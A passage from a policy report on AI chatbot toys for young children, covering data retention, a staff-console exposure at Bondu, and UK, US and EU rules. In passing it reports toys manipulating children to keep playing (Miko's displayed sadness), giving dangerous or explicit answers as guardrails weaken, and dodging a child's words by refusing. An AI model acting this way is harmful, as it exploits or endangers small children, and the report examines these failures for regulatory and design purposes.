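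Makers also use conversations to improve their products. Bondu says it continuously reviewed interactions during its test programme. Developers need to see failures, such as a misheard word or an answer that upset a child. A large collection makes rare failures easier to find. Developers rarely need to know whose conversation it was, so they could work from a sample from families who agreed to take part.

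Bondu also sells a subscription, from $19.99 a month, that includes weekly "child development insights". This gives the company a commercial reason to analyse what children say. If Bondu stores the insights, a leak could reveal its assessment of a child as well as the conversations behind it.

### How long four makers keep conversations

Bondu's *Privacy Policy* (2025), FoloToy's *Privacy Policy* (2025) and Miko's policy differ widely. Curio's periods in this table come from its descriptions for parents.

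| Maker | Child's voice recordings | Transcripts | What parents can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondu | Not kept after transcription | Until 12 months after the account closes | Full chat history |
| Miko | Deleted after processing | Until the account is deleted | Progress and usage reports |
| FoloToy | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours, or longer for safety analysis | No transcripts |
| Curio | Deleted after transcription | 90 days | Full transcripts |

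Bondu's retention period starts only when a parent closes the account. If a family stops using the toy but leaves the account open, the policy sets no date for deleting the transcripts, though a parent can delete them. This is hard to reconcile with the US rule against keeping children's data indefinitely.

Miko deletes inactive accounts, but its policy is unclear about when. Miko defines an account as inactive after 24 months without use and says it deletes the data 24 months after that, which is four years after the last use. Another paragraph of the policy implies that deletion happens at the end of the first 24 months. If a child stops using the robot at age four, Miko could therefore keep the transcripts until the child is six or eight. Copies may also remain in encrypted backups for a further period, with 90 days given as an example.

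Miko says it saves transcripts without personal data. Software can easily remove the account name, but a child may mention her grandmother's name, her nursery and the colour of her front door. Bondu's *Privacy & Security* also describes conversation data as "anonymized", but Bondu lets parents read their own child's chats, so it must have a way to link each conversation to a family.

Outsiders can rarely check whether companies follow their privacy policies. Bondu says in its policy that it doesn't keep audio after transcribing it, but Thacker reports that the company stored recordings and deleted them automatically after a set period. Bondu also says that it doesn't share transcribed text with OpenAI, but Thacker noticed that the system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Both statements could be true if Bondu ran GPT-5 through another company's cloud service, but a parent reading the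 policy would be unlikely to guess that either model was involved.

Miko's statements about faces are just as hard to reconcile. On a web page for parents, Miko says it stores no facial recognition data. Its privacy policy says that training the robot to recognise a face happens entirely on the device, but also allows Miko to store biometric data for up to three years after the last use. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked why Miko needed to keep the data that long.

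### Storing less and protecting the rest

The surest way to prevent a leak from a company's server is not to send the conversation there. The Open Toys kit works this way, but the family has to maintain the system. A cheap toy can't run a large model, so a maker that ran everything on the toy would probably have to accept simpler conversation. Miko does only part of the work on the device, where it trains the robot to recognise its wake word and stores videos made with the camera. Data stored on a toy can still reach strangers if the family sells the toy. Miko deletes photos and videos in the camera app when the owner unlinks the robot, but a parent has to remember to unlink it before the sale.

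Deleting audio immediately is easier. It prevents anyone from stealing recordings to imitate a child's voice, and the toy can still keep the conversation as text. But nobody can then check the transcript against what the child said. If the software transcribed "Wabbit" as "Robert", the only record is wrong. The Bondu exposure also shows that text alone can reveal most of what a family would want to keep private.

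Deleting conversations sooner would have limited the damage at Bondu. If the company had received conversations at a steady rate over 18 months and had kept each one for 90 days, the console would have held about 8,000 of them instead of 50,000. With FoloToy's 24-hour limit, it would have held fewer than 100. But parents can't read FoloToy's transcripts, and a mother who learns on Monday that the bear frightened her son on Saturday has no record to show the company. A maker could reduce this problem by keeping transcripts for a week or two and letting parents save any they want for longer on their own phones.

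Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Bondu says it now encrypts conversations while they travel over the internet and while they are stored. This protects a family if someone intercepts the traffic or steals a disk. Encryption would not have stopped Thacker and Margolis, because a staff console has to unscramble the transcripts for whoever is logged in.

Separate keys would offer more protection. If each family's key existed only on the parent's phone, someone who got into the console couldn't read the transcripts. The company's server would still have to process the child's words in readable form for a few seconds to produce a reply, and any safety check would have to run during that time. The toy could use its memory of earlier conversations only when the phone made the key available, and a parent who lost the phone might lose the history. A less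 drastic version would leave the keys with the company but let an employee open one family's records only while helping that family, and log every access. This would keep one careless login from exposing every child's records, but it would slow customer support.

Outside audits can find mistakes that a company has missed, but it matters what the auditors examine. Before the discovery, Thacker noticed that Bondu's website advertised two certifications. In its FAQ, the company now cites approval by the FCC, the US communications regulator, and certification by kidSAFE, a children's privacy programme, as evidence of thorough third-party testing. FCC approval concerns a toy's radio signals, not who can read its transcripts. Miko also cited kidSAFE, and Blackburn and Blumenthal asked what testing the programme had done on Miko's devices.

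A useful audit would include an attempt to break in, repeated after major changes to the software. Such tests may be too expensive for a small toy company, and they can't guarantee that no errors remain. Bondu says it now carries out regular penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission. Thacker says that after the exposure Bondu also began setting up a programme to reward outsiders who report flaws. Margolis found the console in about 30 minutes, so even a brief test before the toy went on sale would probably have found it.

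## Britain's Children's Code and the design of systems for under-fives

A company that sells a talking toy in Britain is supposed to consider children's needs while designing the product. The main guide to doing this is the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Age-appropriate design means building a service around the needs and abilities of the ages likely to use it, with protective settings on by default. The Code took effect in September 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and gave companies a year to adapt.

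### Legal force and reach

The Code explains how companies should apply the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, when children use an online service. Ignoring one of its 15 standards is not automatically illegal, but the courts and the regulator must take the Code into account. A company that ignores it will also find it harder to show that it uses data fairly, as the ICO explains in *Age appropriate design* (2022). Fines for breaking the underlying law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

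The Code covers online services that under-18s will probably use, even if the company didn't make them for children. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so OpenAI could hardly claim that under-18s are unlikely to use it. The US children's privacy rule is narrower: it applies to a general chatbot only if the provider knows that a particular user is under 13. A provider covered by the Code must either establish its users' ages, with a level of certainty that suits the risks, or apply the Code's standards to everyone.

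This only partly helps a child on a borrowed phone. If OpenAI has good evidence that a British parent in the position of Josh, the father in Ohio, is an adult, it could give that parent adult settings, and the four-year-old using the phone would get them too. The ICO asks services to offer separate profiles on shared devices whenever possible, but a parent still has to set one up.

The ICO's standard for toys, *Connected toys and devices*, gives the example of a talking teddy bear that sends a child's speech to the maker's servers to personalise its replies. The Code does not cover a toy that keeps all its data on the device. A maker that buys its conversation software from another company is still responsible for following the Code, and must make sure that company follows it too. Foreign makers are also responsible if they offer their toys to people in the UK, though the ICO would probably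 struggle to collect a fine from a small seller with no British office.

The ICO does not regulate content, but one of the code's standards requires companies to keep their published promises. A maker that advertises a toy as suitable for three-year-olds needs systems to ensure that it is. Otherwise, its collection of children's data may be unfair. The maker of the Alilo bunny markets it for children as young as 3, but the toy gave PIRG's testers explicit answers. The bunny could therefore raise a data protection question in Britain as well as a safety one.

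### What the Code assumes about the youngest children

The youngest of the Code's five age bands runs from birth to five. These children can't read or are just starting to, so the ICO considers written information of very limited use to them. From about three they begin to see things from another person's point of view, but are easily fooled by appearances. They can follow a simple rule, but probably not a complicated one, and they have little ability to manage their own time online.

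The Code treats under-fives differently from older children. If a ten-year-old tries to weaken a privacy setting, the service should explain the consequences. If a four-year-old tries, it should play an audio or video message telling the child to leave the setting alone or fetch an adult, without explaining why. The service should give the full privacy notice to the parents.

This is sensible for a child who presses every button, but the ICO acknowledged that there was relatively little evidence on how children under six understand the digital world, particularly those under four. It cited anecdotal evidence that many were already online. It mentioned talking dolls and teddies, but not toys that could generate a new answer to anything a child said.

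### Eight standards applied to a toy owl

This table applies the British standards to the plush owl used earlier as an example for the US rule, which talks to a four-year-old, stores transcripts for parents and uses another company's language model. The designs are illustrations, not rulings by the ICO.

| Standard | A design that would probably meet it | A design that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
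| Best interests | The owl ends a story when the child has had enough | The owl asks about the family to help sell a subscription |
| Impact assessment | The maker tries the owl with families and fixes problems before launch | The maker fills in the form after the owl is in the shops |
| Default settings | Long-term memory stays off until a parent chooses it | Memory and personalised offers are on from the start |
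| Data minimisation | The maker deletes recordings after transcribing them | The maker keeps every recording in case it proves useful |
| Data sharing | The model provider gets only the words it needs for a reply | The maker sells transcripts to other companies |
| Parental controls | The owl tells the child aloud that a parent can read their chats | A parent reads the chats and the child gets no sign of it |
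| Nudges | The owl sends a child who wants to change a setting to a grown-up | The owl offers a new song if the child gives their full name |
| Connected toys | A light shows when the owl is recording, and a switch disconnects it | The owl records the room whenever it has power |

A maker can put the child's interests first and still earn money. The ICO accepts that companies have commercial interests, but says these are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

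The impact assessment is a written study of how the owl's use of data could harm children, and the maker must complete it before launch. It should cover physical and emotional harm as well as risks such as compulsive use or weakened parental authority. The ICO expects larger companies to consult children or parents in most cases. If the maker finds a high risk that it is not reducing, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The maker would probably also have to review the assessment if it switched to another company's model, since that company would then receive the child's words.

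The ICO's *Sample Data protection impact assessment* shows makers how to carry out an assessment, using an imaginary connected toy. A toy manufacturer and the law firm DLA Piper helped prepare it, and the ICO still labels it a beta version. ForHumanity, a group that develops audits of AI systems, identifies four risks in the example in its *Appendix C* (2022), including data sharing that is on by default and devices that gather data in private spaces without clear safeguards. Publishing an assessment is good practice but not compulsory, so parents may never see the one for a toy they are considering.

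Memory is likely to cause the most argument over default settings. A company needn't offer a privacy setting for data that is essential to its core service, but optional personalisation must stay off until someone turns it on. A maker like Bondu could argue that remembering the child is part of its toy's core service. The ICO says it will look carefully at such claims. Because a toy can hold a conversation without records of earlier weeks, a cautious maker would treat long-term memory as optional.

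The maker needs a compelling reason to share a child's data, and that reason must take account of the child's best interests. Protecting a child from abuse is one such reason. The owl can't reply without sending the child's words to its model, so that sharing should be easy to defend. Letting the provider train future models on those words would be much harder to justify, because it mainly benefits the company.

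The parental controls standard protects children from secret monitoring, even by their parents. If a service lets parents monitor a child's activity, the ICO asks it to show the child an obvious sign, such as a lit icon, while they are doing so. Children in the youngest band should also get a spoken or video explanation that the monitoring is to help keep them safe. The ICO is concerned that constant monitoring may leave children with less sense of a private space, though this matters less for a four-year-old than for a teenager of fourteen. Telling a young child about monitoring in a short spoken message is still more honest than saying nothing, but a four-year-old may forget the message within minutes and will not understand the light until someone explains it.

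The code's standard on nudges covers only attempts to get more data or weaken privacy. A toy that begs a child to stay may break the standard on harmful uses of data. The ICO considers data-driven features that make it hard for children to stop likely to be unfair under the law. If a toy owl says, "But we haven't talked about your new baby sister yet," it is using something the child told it to prolong the game. The Miko 3 robot's display of sadness when a tester wanted to leave would be harder to challenge, because it may not have depended on personal data. For the youngest children, the ICO recommends nudges to take breaks and a way to pause a game without losing progress.

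A toy also shouldn't collect personal data while it is listening for its name. PIRG found that Curio's Grok listened to nearby conversations whenever it was switched on, which would be hard to reconcile with this guidance. The ICO wants the default settings to suit any child who might visit, which gives some protection to a friend whose parents don't know about the toy. It also asks makers to let buyers read the privacy information before they pay. The ICO's audit checklist, also called *Connected toys and devices*, adds clear contracts with outside suppliers and encryption of data in transit.

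### When a parent's consent is necessary

Article 8 of the GDPR sets an age below which children can't consent for themselves to an online service's use of their data. The EU sets it at 16 but lets each country lower it to 13, and Britain chose 13. A four-year-old is too young to consent in every country.

But Article 8 applies only if the company relies on consent, one of several legal grounds for using data. In the United States, the owl's maker generally needs a parent's verified permission before collecting any data. In Britain, it could not safely rely on a contract with a four-year-old, but it could rely on its "legitimate interests" for the owl's basic functions if it has a good reason to use the data and the child's interests don't outweigh that reason.

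The ICO advises against asking for consent to processing that a service can't work without, because a family that refused couldn't use the service. This is logical and spares parents some meaningless tick-boxes. But a British parent may never get the clear yes-or-no question that an American parent should get, and so has to trust the maker's judgement of the child's interests.

The maker would have stronger reasons to ask for consent to extras, such as using conversations for research. The ICO's *Using children's information*, updated in May 2026, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to verify that the person who consents has parental responsibility. Unlike the US rule, British guidance doesn't give companies a fixed list of approved methods. They can take account of the risk and the available technology, and the ICO would rather they use checks that return a simple yes or no than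 collect passport scans.

A harder problem arises when a child tells the owl that Daddy is in hospital. Health information is specially protected, and a company needs an additional legal condition to use it, often explicit consent. The owl's maker can't know the subject will come up before the child mentions it, and the information is about the father, who may not have agreed to anything. Deleting the remark straight after replying would limit the harm, but the maker would still have processed it.

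### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put part of the Code's approach into legislation. Section 81 applies to online services that children are likely to use. When a company decides how to build data protection into such a service, it must consider how best to protect and support children, their limited awareness of risks and rights, and their different needs at different ages. The duty has applied since 5 February 2026, according to the official business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

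*New UK data law*, from the children's digital rights group 5Rights Foundation, reports that the change came from an amendment by Baroness Kidron, the group's honorary president. The new duty requires companies to consider children's needs, but they may still weigh factors such as cost. A toy maker could decide, for instance, that a spoken privacy message was too expensive, but it would have to be able to show that it had considered children who can't read. Companies that already follow the Code are likely to comply, so the duty should matter most to those that had treated the Code as optional.

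The ICO's *Data protection by design and by default* gives the example of a social media company that adds an AI chat feature. The company assesses the risks, tests the feature, releases it to a small group first, and lets people easily remove it and delete what they entered. A toy maker could take similar steps, starting with a few dozen families. But Bondu ran a long test programme with families and still left its console exposed, so a gradual launch does not replace a security test.

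In May 2026 the ICO updated its guidance on children's data to reflect the new Act, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses. The business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, last updated in August, still lists the Code's original 15 standards. Shadow AI Watch reports that regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to write a separate code on AI and automated decisions, with specific guidance on children's data. According to the law firm CMS's *UK data protection*, the ICO has yet to produce that code. In the meantime, makers of AI toys have to apply standards written for simpler products.

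### Enforcement so far

The ICO has penalised companies over children's data, but its best-known recent cases have little to do with preschoolers. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million and also fined MediaLab, owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, according to the notes to Mondaq's *The ICO rates the top ten most popular mobile games*.

The regulator also tries to persuade companies to change without fining them. The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update December 2025* (2025) says that improvements made between April 2024 and October 2025 affected more than three million child users on several platforms. That figure counts the children who used the changed services and does not measure how much they benefited. Howse's *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (2026) reported in August that the ICO had extended this work by six months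 and was expanding it to mobile games.

*Five years of the Children's Code*, by the campaign group 5Rights Foundation, credits the Code with making private accounts and nights without notifications more common, but argues that weak enforcement has kept it from achieving what it promised. It also cites research by Steve Wood, for a centre at the London School of Economics, which found that some companies are moving from built-in protections to tools that parents or children must switch on. This shifts the work of protecting children back to parents, as Google's controls for Gemini do once a parent has turned the chatbot on.

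Mortimer (2026) reported in November that the UK government, Amazon and eBay were investigating an AI chatbot toy, a plush bunny for toddlers, that had given sexualised replies. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, though some makers may have tested their toys without publishing the results. The Code would require an impact assessment for each toy it covers, so the ICO could begin by asking the makers for theirs.

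In April 2026 the ICO also launched a campaign urging parents to explain online privacy to their children aged 4 to 11, according to MLex's *Children's online privacy risks prompt UK data protection campaign for parents* (2026). This conflicts slightly with the ICO's advice that services should give the youngest children rules instead of explanations. A parent can at least repeat an explanation and check whether the child has understood it, but a four-year-old will not be able to judge how a toy company uses data.

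### How a toy should talk to a small child

The Code covers children's data in detail but gives little guidance on how a toy should word its replies. In its broader guidance on AI and children, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, asks governments and companies to support children's development and wellbeing as well as protect their privacy. These aims are useful, but designers still have to decide what a toy should say when a child is crying.

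England's Department for Education updated its safety standards for generative AI in education in January 2026. The standards address emotional dependence, manipulation and signs of distress. However, the department wrote them for products that schools and colleges use, so they don't bind the maker of a toy that parents buy for home.

The education researcher Nomisha Kurian uses the term "empathy gap" for a weakness in AI systems that matters a great deal with young children. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, summarise it as a tendency to favour affirming talk over a real assessment of risk. A language model can produce a kind sentence because kind sentences usually follow sad ones, without working out whether the child is safe. A toy's friendly tone could therefore reassure a parent listening from the next room even though the toy has missed what is wrong.

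Small children need a friendly partner, but a toy that says it loves or misses a child may lead the child to believe it has feelings. One solution is for the toy to say that it has none. Hallitschke and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents found a chatbot that did this less likeable and less emotionally close than one that spoke like a friend. Those who preferred the friendlier chatbot also reported more distress and poorer relationships. If small children react in the same way, a toy that says it has no feelings would be safer but less popular with them.

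Being honest with preschoolers about what a toy is may not work, since most of the young children in Ying Xu's study of smart speakers thought the device had feelings. A maker could instead have the toy express warmth about the game rather than about its relationship with the child. For example, "What a good rocket!" is friendly without suggesting that the toy has been lonely.

A toy that remembers a child's fear of dogs can avoid a frightening story, but somebody has to store that information. The Code allows a company to keep only the data it needs for features that a child is "actively and knowingly" using. A three-year-old can't knowingly use a memory stored on a distant server, so a parent has to make this choice. The toy could instead ask the child to tell it about the dog again. This would require no long-term storage and would give the child practice at telling a story, though some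 children would find it annoying.

A maker worried about bad advice may instruct a toy to refuse difficult subjects. The toy Gabbo seems to have refused in this way when a girl said she loved it. But if a child says "I'm scared" and the toy changes the subject, the child gets no help. A reply such as "That sounds scary. Let's find a grown-up" is short enough for a three-year-old to follow and doesn't require the toy to act as a counsellor.

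Alerting an adult to a child's worrying remark works only if a safe adult is nearby. A school has staff trained in child protection who can respond to a warning, but a toy at home can usually alert only the parents, and a parent may be the person the child fears. The Code permits sharing data to protect a child, but that doesn't settle when a company should contact the authorities about a remark that its software may have misheard. A toy maker would need trained people to review serious cases, and few small companies are likely to have them.

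### Whether families choose the safer product

A well-designed system does not protect children whose families use something else. Hallitschke and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call this problem "protective-design pre-emption". Children get used to general chatbots before safer versions appear, and then see little reason to switch. OpenAI, for example, introduced parental controls almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. Children also have reason to stay with general chatbots because these are easier to get, often more capable, and used by other children.

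The paper cites a US survey of older children in which only 4% named an educational AI platform as the one they used most. In Estonia, secondary pupils who had a special learning app still used other AI platforms more often, and commonly complained that the app asked too many questions. These findings fit the argument but don't prove it, because children may prefer the better product, whichever came first. The paper collects no new data and acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically measured the effect.

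The argument also needs adjusting for preschoolers, who rarely choose their own software and don't compare chatbots with classmates, so their parents' habits matter more. A father who already has ChatGPT on his phone can start a conversation about trains in seconds, whereas a safer children's product may need a new account, a subscription and a parent's verified consent. Every protective step makes the unprotected chatbot a little more attractive to a busy parent. This is a reason to build protections into general products too, and to keep the setup of children's products short.

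The best evidence that a protective design works comes from much older children. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students, those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI than those who had practised without it. Scores for students whose chatbot gave hints instead of full answers did not differ significantly from those of students who had practised without AI. The guardrail prevented the harm, but because four-year-olds don't have homework to hand over to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether a similar rule would help them.

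With young children, researchers have tested a few designs that resemble these protections, such as the hints in Xu's talking cartoon and the stories that parents helped plan for the ELLA robot. Only the cartoon trials had a comparison group. Jenny Gibson's suggested reply to "I love you" is still a proposal. Hallitschke and colleagues note that researchers have not studied how CARE, a recent framework for chatbot design, affects parasocial bonds.

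The studies of preschoolers described so far didn't test the Code's recording light, its spoken notice about monitoring or its prompts to fetch an adult. These features would be inexpensive to test. Researchers could give children two versions of the same toy, one with a light and a spoken notice and one with neither, then ask, "Who can hear what you tell the toy?" They could also check whether a child who hears "Let's find a grown-up" goes to find one.

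## European Union product rules for toys that contain AI

The plush owl answers a four-year-old using another company's language model. If its maker wants to sell it in the European Union, the GDPR governs the child's data, including parental consent, and product law covers whether the owl is safe enough to sell. Before selling it, the maker must check it against every product law that applies and attach a CE marking, which is the maker's own declaration that the toy complies.

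The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), sets no particular requirements for AI, privacy or cybersecurity. It leaves these to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and to separate laws on radio equipment and digital products. The owl's maker therefore has to consult several laws to work out what the toy may say.

The regulation covers products that a parent could reasonably assume, from their functions and appearance, are meant for children under 14 to play with. Calling a toy owl a "learning companion" wouldn't exempt it. Entertainment software and ordinary computers are not toys, so the toy rules don't protect a child who uses a chatbot on a parent's phone.

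### The dates that now apply

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone some of its duties, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main effect for toys is that the rules on high-risk AI will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the new dates from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives this date for products covered by EU safety laws, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* includes toys among those products.

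| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2011 | The 2009 Toy Safety Directive |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| 1 August 2025 | Security and privacy rules for toys that use wifi or Bluetooth |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to make clear to people that they are talking to AI |
| 11 September 2026 | The duty to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting |
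| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in toys |
| 1 August 2030 | The Toy Safety Regulation's requirements for toys |

A toy owl that contains AI and goes on sale this Christmas has to comply with the 2009 Toy Safety Directive and the AI Act's ban on certain AI practices, but the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply to it.

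### The ban on exploiting a child's age

The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers effects as well as objectives, so the company need not have intended the distortion. *Prohibited practices*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a practice is illegal only if it meets every condition.

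The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the EU's ban on certain AI practices to toys. The law firm Wiggin reports that one example is an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges. If such a toy dared a four-year-old to jump from a higher stair each time, it would exploit the child's trust, change the child's behaviour and probably cause an injury. Another example is a game that analyses children's behaviour and uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play.

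Most of the bad behaviour that testers have found in AI toys is harder to fit under the ban. A toy that says it will be sad if the child leaves may well exploit the child's age and keep the child playing, but a few more minutes of play is hardly significant harm, and no one has yet measured any lasting effect. Kumma told testers where to find matches in answer to a question. A child who asks that already wants the matches, so it is doubtful that the answer distorts the child's behaviour. The answer is still dangerous, but other rules are better suited to dealing with it.

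Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, which might not deter a maker whose toy sells well because children find it hard to stop playing with it.

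### When a toy's AI is high-risk

AI in a toy counts as high-risk if it is either a "safety component" of the toy or itself a toy, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a toy maker can't avoid the high-risk label by choosing to check its own product. Many toy makers may do their own checks, but only if they follow official European standards. The Commission regards that requirement as equivalent to outside scrutiny, so a toy checked by its maker can still meet the outside assessment condition.

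The owl's status therefore depends mostly on whether its chatbot is a safety component, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. Under the Commission's draft, software that makes a gas heater more efficient is a safety component if a fault could cause a carbon monoxide leak, even though its purpose is unrelated to safety. Software that recommends music in a connected toy isn't one, because a bad recommendation wouldn't hurt anyone.

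A chatbot is a less clear case than the heater or the music. The draft counts incorrect outputs as possible failures and includes harm to mental health. If a toy owl tells a four-year-old how to light a match, that is an incorrect output, and the child could get burned. But the draft covers hazards associated with the product, and the matches belong to the household. It also requires a real danger rather than a theoretical one. The better reading is that an open-ended chatbot for preschoolers is a safety component, because testers have repeatedly got such toys to give dangerous instructions. However, the draft doesn't discuss talking toys, and a maker could reasonably argue the opposite.

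Adding safety features to a toy might cause its AI to be classed as a safety component. The draft judges a system's purpose by its instructions, technical documents and advertising. If the maker advertises software that detects danger in a child's words and alerts a parent, as Bondu does, that software seems to have a safety function. A filter intended to stop dangerous advice might have one too. A maker that adds such protections could therefore have more legal duties than one that leaves them out, which is a poor incentive. The Commission could remove that incentive by confirming that the chatbot itself is a safety component.

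One could also argue that the whole owl is an AI system that is itself a toy, so the question of components would not matter. The music example suggests otherwise, because it treats the AI as one part of a toy. The draft is not binding, and the consultation on it closed in June 2026, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

A toy can also become high-risk by reading emotions. The AI Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, but defines it as inferring feelings from biometric data. A toy owl that judged from the sound of a child's voice that she was sad would probably qualify, but probably not if it relied only on the transcribed words "I'm sad". The maker of a toy that qualified would have to comply eight months earlier, in December 2027.

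### What the high-risk duties would involve

If the owl's AI is high-risk, the toy's maker takes on the duties of an AI provider, even though another company built the model. Jones Day lists risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight among the main duties.

- **Risk management:** The maker identifies foreseeable dangers to children, tests the owl against them and repeats this throughout its life. An hour-long conversation is an obvious test, because Kumma's guardrails weakened over time.
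- **Data quality:** The data used to train and test the system must suit its users. Speech recognition tested only on adults would be a poor choice for three-year-olds.
- **Human oversight:** A person must be able to monitor the system and stop it. With the owl this is usually a parent, so a time limit has to work, which Miko's did not when PIRG tested it.
- **Records:** The system must log events automatically, and the maker generally keeps the logs for at least six months. A log can record that a filter blocked a reply without storing what the child said.

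The data duty is the hardest for a small toy company, because it has no access to the training data of a model it rents. The AI Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier provides the information and technical access the company needs. But a large supplier can offer only its standard terms, and the company must then accept them or find another model.

An outside assessor, called a notified body, would check the AI together with the rest of the toy. The maker could avoid using a notified body only by following official standards that cover both the toy's safety and the AI requirements.

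Whether or not the owl's AI is high-risk, the maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Few four-year-olds have that level of knowledge. According to the Act's introduction, designers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of their age. A sentence on the box is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a short spoken explanation would be better.

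### What the new toy regulation adds

The 2009 directive sets a general safety requirement for toys and detailed rules for physical, chemical, electrical and similar dangers. The new regulation tightens the chemical rules most, but also changes several rules for connected toys.

| | 2009 directive | 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Not mentioned separately | The safety assessment should consider it for connected toys, where appropriate |
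| Toys with AI or internet access | No specific assessment rule | The assessment must consider children's particular vulnerabilities |
| Changes by software after sale | No specific rule | Can make whoever changes the toy legally its manufacturer |
| Proof of compliance | A declaration by the maker | A digital product passport that buyers can open |

The regulation's cautious wording on mental health appears in its introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but does not itself create duties. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* is similarly cautious, saying that makers "should, where appropriate" ensure that digital toys don't put children's mental health at risk. The binding text forbids risks to "safety or health", which could easily include mental health. But the hazards it requires every assessment to cover, which range from chemicals to radioactivity, do not include conversation.

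Under the EU's toy safety regulation, a maker may check its own toy only if official standards cover all the relevant safety requirements its assessment has identified. If the maker of an AI toy records that it might frighten or manipulate a child, and no standard covers that danger, the toy would seem to need an outside examination. If the maker doesn't identify the danger, it can approve the toy itself. The regulation's introduction is more lenient, mentioning only standards for the "particular" requirements, such as those on flammability. Regulators should resolve this inconsistency before 2030, because the current wording gives makers an incentive to assess their toys less thoroughly.

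Parents will be able to open the product passport before buying a toy, without registering or giving a password. The passport must list the EU laws the toy complies with and any notified body that examined the toy. It doesn't have to name the language model, so it falls well short of the label Goodacre proposed. Customs will automatically check that an imported toy has a registered passport, but the check doesn't prove that the toy is safe.

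Toys already on the market under the old directive may stay on sale after August 2030. Until then, authorities can use the directive's general safety requirement against a dangerous talking toy. The European Commission's *Toy safety* describes the directive as offering the same choice between self-checking and outside verification, so the Commission's reasoning about high-risk toys should also apply between 2028 and 2030.

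### Protecting the toy from intruders

The owl uses wifi, so the EU's radio equipment rules require it to protect personal data and privacy and include safeguards against fraud. The Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to design products securely, fix weaknesses and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It will cover a maker's own remote software if the product can't work without it. That probably includes the owl's server, where an error like Bondu's would expose children's conversations even if the toy itself were secure.

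The Act puts internet-connected toys that speak, film or track location in a stricter class of "important" products. Their makers must have the toys' security assessed by an outside organisation, called a notified body, unless they follow suitable official standards or a recognised certification scheme. A notified body could examine the owl's login system, but a pass would not mean that the owl's advice is safe.

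Germany acted against an insecure talking doll, My Friend Cayla, long before these rules existed. The doll did not use generative AI. It connected to a phone by Bluetooth and used an internet service to answer children's questions. The Bluetooth connection had no effective protection, so a stranger nearby could connect to the doll, listen to a child and talk to them through it. Norway's consumer council publicised the problem in December 2016.

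In February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur banned the Cayla doll as a hidden listening device. German telecommunications law prohibited transmitters that were disguised as everyday objects and particularly suited to secret listening. Legislators had plainly written the law with spies in mind, but it also covered a doll with a concealed microphone and an open connection. The agency did not have to show that anyone had spied on a child.

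The ban covered possession as well as sale, so families who had already bought the Cayla doll now owned an illegal device. The agency told parents to destroy it but did not plan to take action against them. The German law did not cover what the doll said to children. The lesson for the owl's maker is to make it obvious when the microphone is active and to prevent strangers from connecting.

### Testing for psychological harm

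Toy inspectors can test for choking hazards by checking whether a part fits into a cylinder about the size of a young child's throat, but there is no comparable test for a toy's conversations. The draft guidelines describe harm to mental health as including trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. This is a high threshold, and a child who becomes too frightened to sleep fits it better than one who gradually plays less with other children.

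An assessor could still test a good deal before the owl goes on sale. It could talk to the owl for an hour, play it recordings of three-year-olds, tell it that a child is sad and check what it does when a child wants to leave. A published standard could set the questions and the number of unacceptable replies allowed. These tests would measure the owl's behaviour, not harm to children. Choking tests also measure only the toy, but doctors know what a small part does in a child's throat, whereas researchers don't yet know how a year of friendly conversation affects a four-year-old.

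The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The Act would focus on design, requiring providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover some general chatbots. It would seem to clearly cover a toy owl that claims to miss a child, if the final definitions include toys. But Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may appear only over time, and the word "likely" does not solve that problem.

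### Who answers when the model changes

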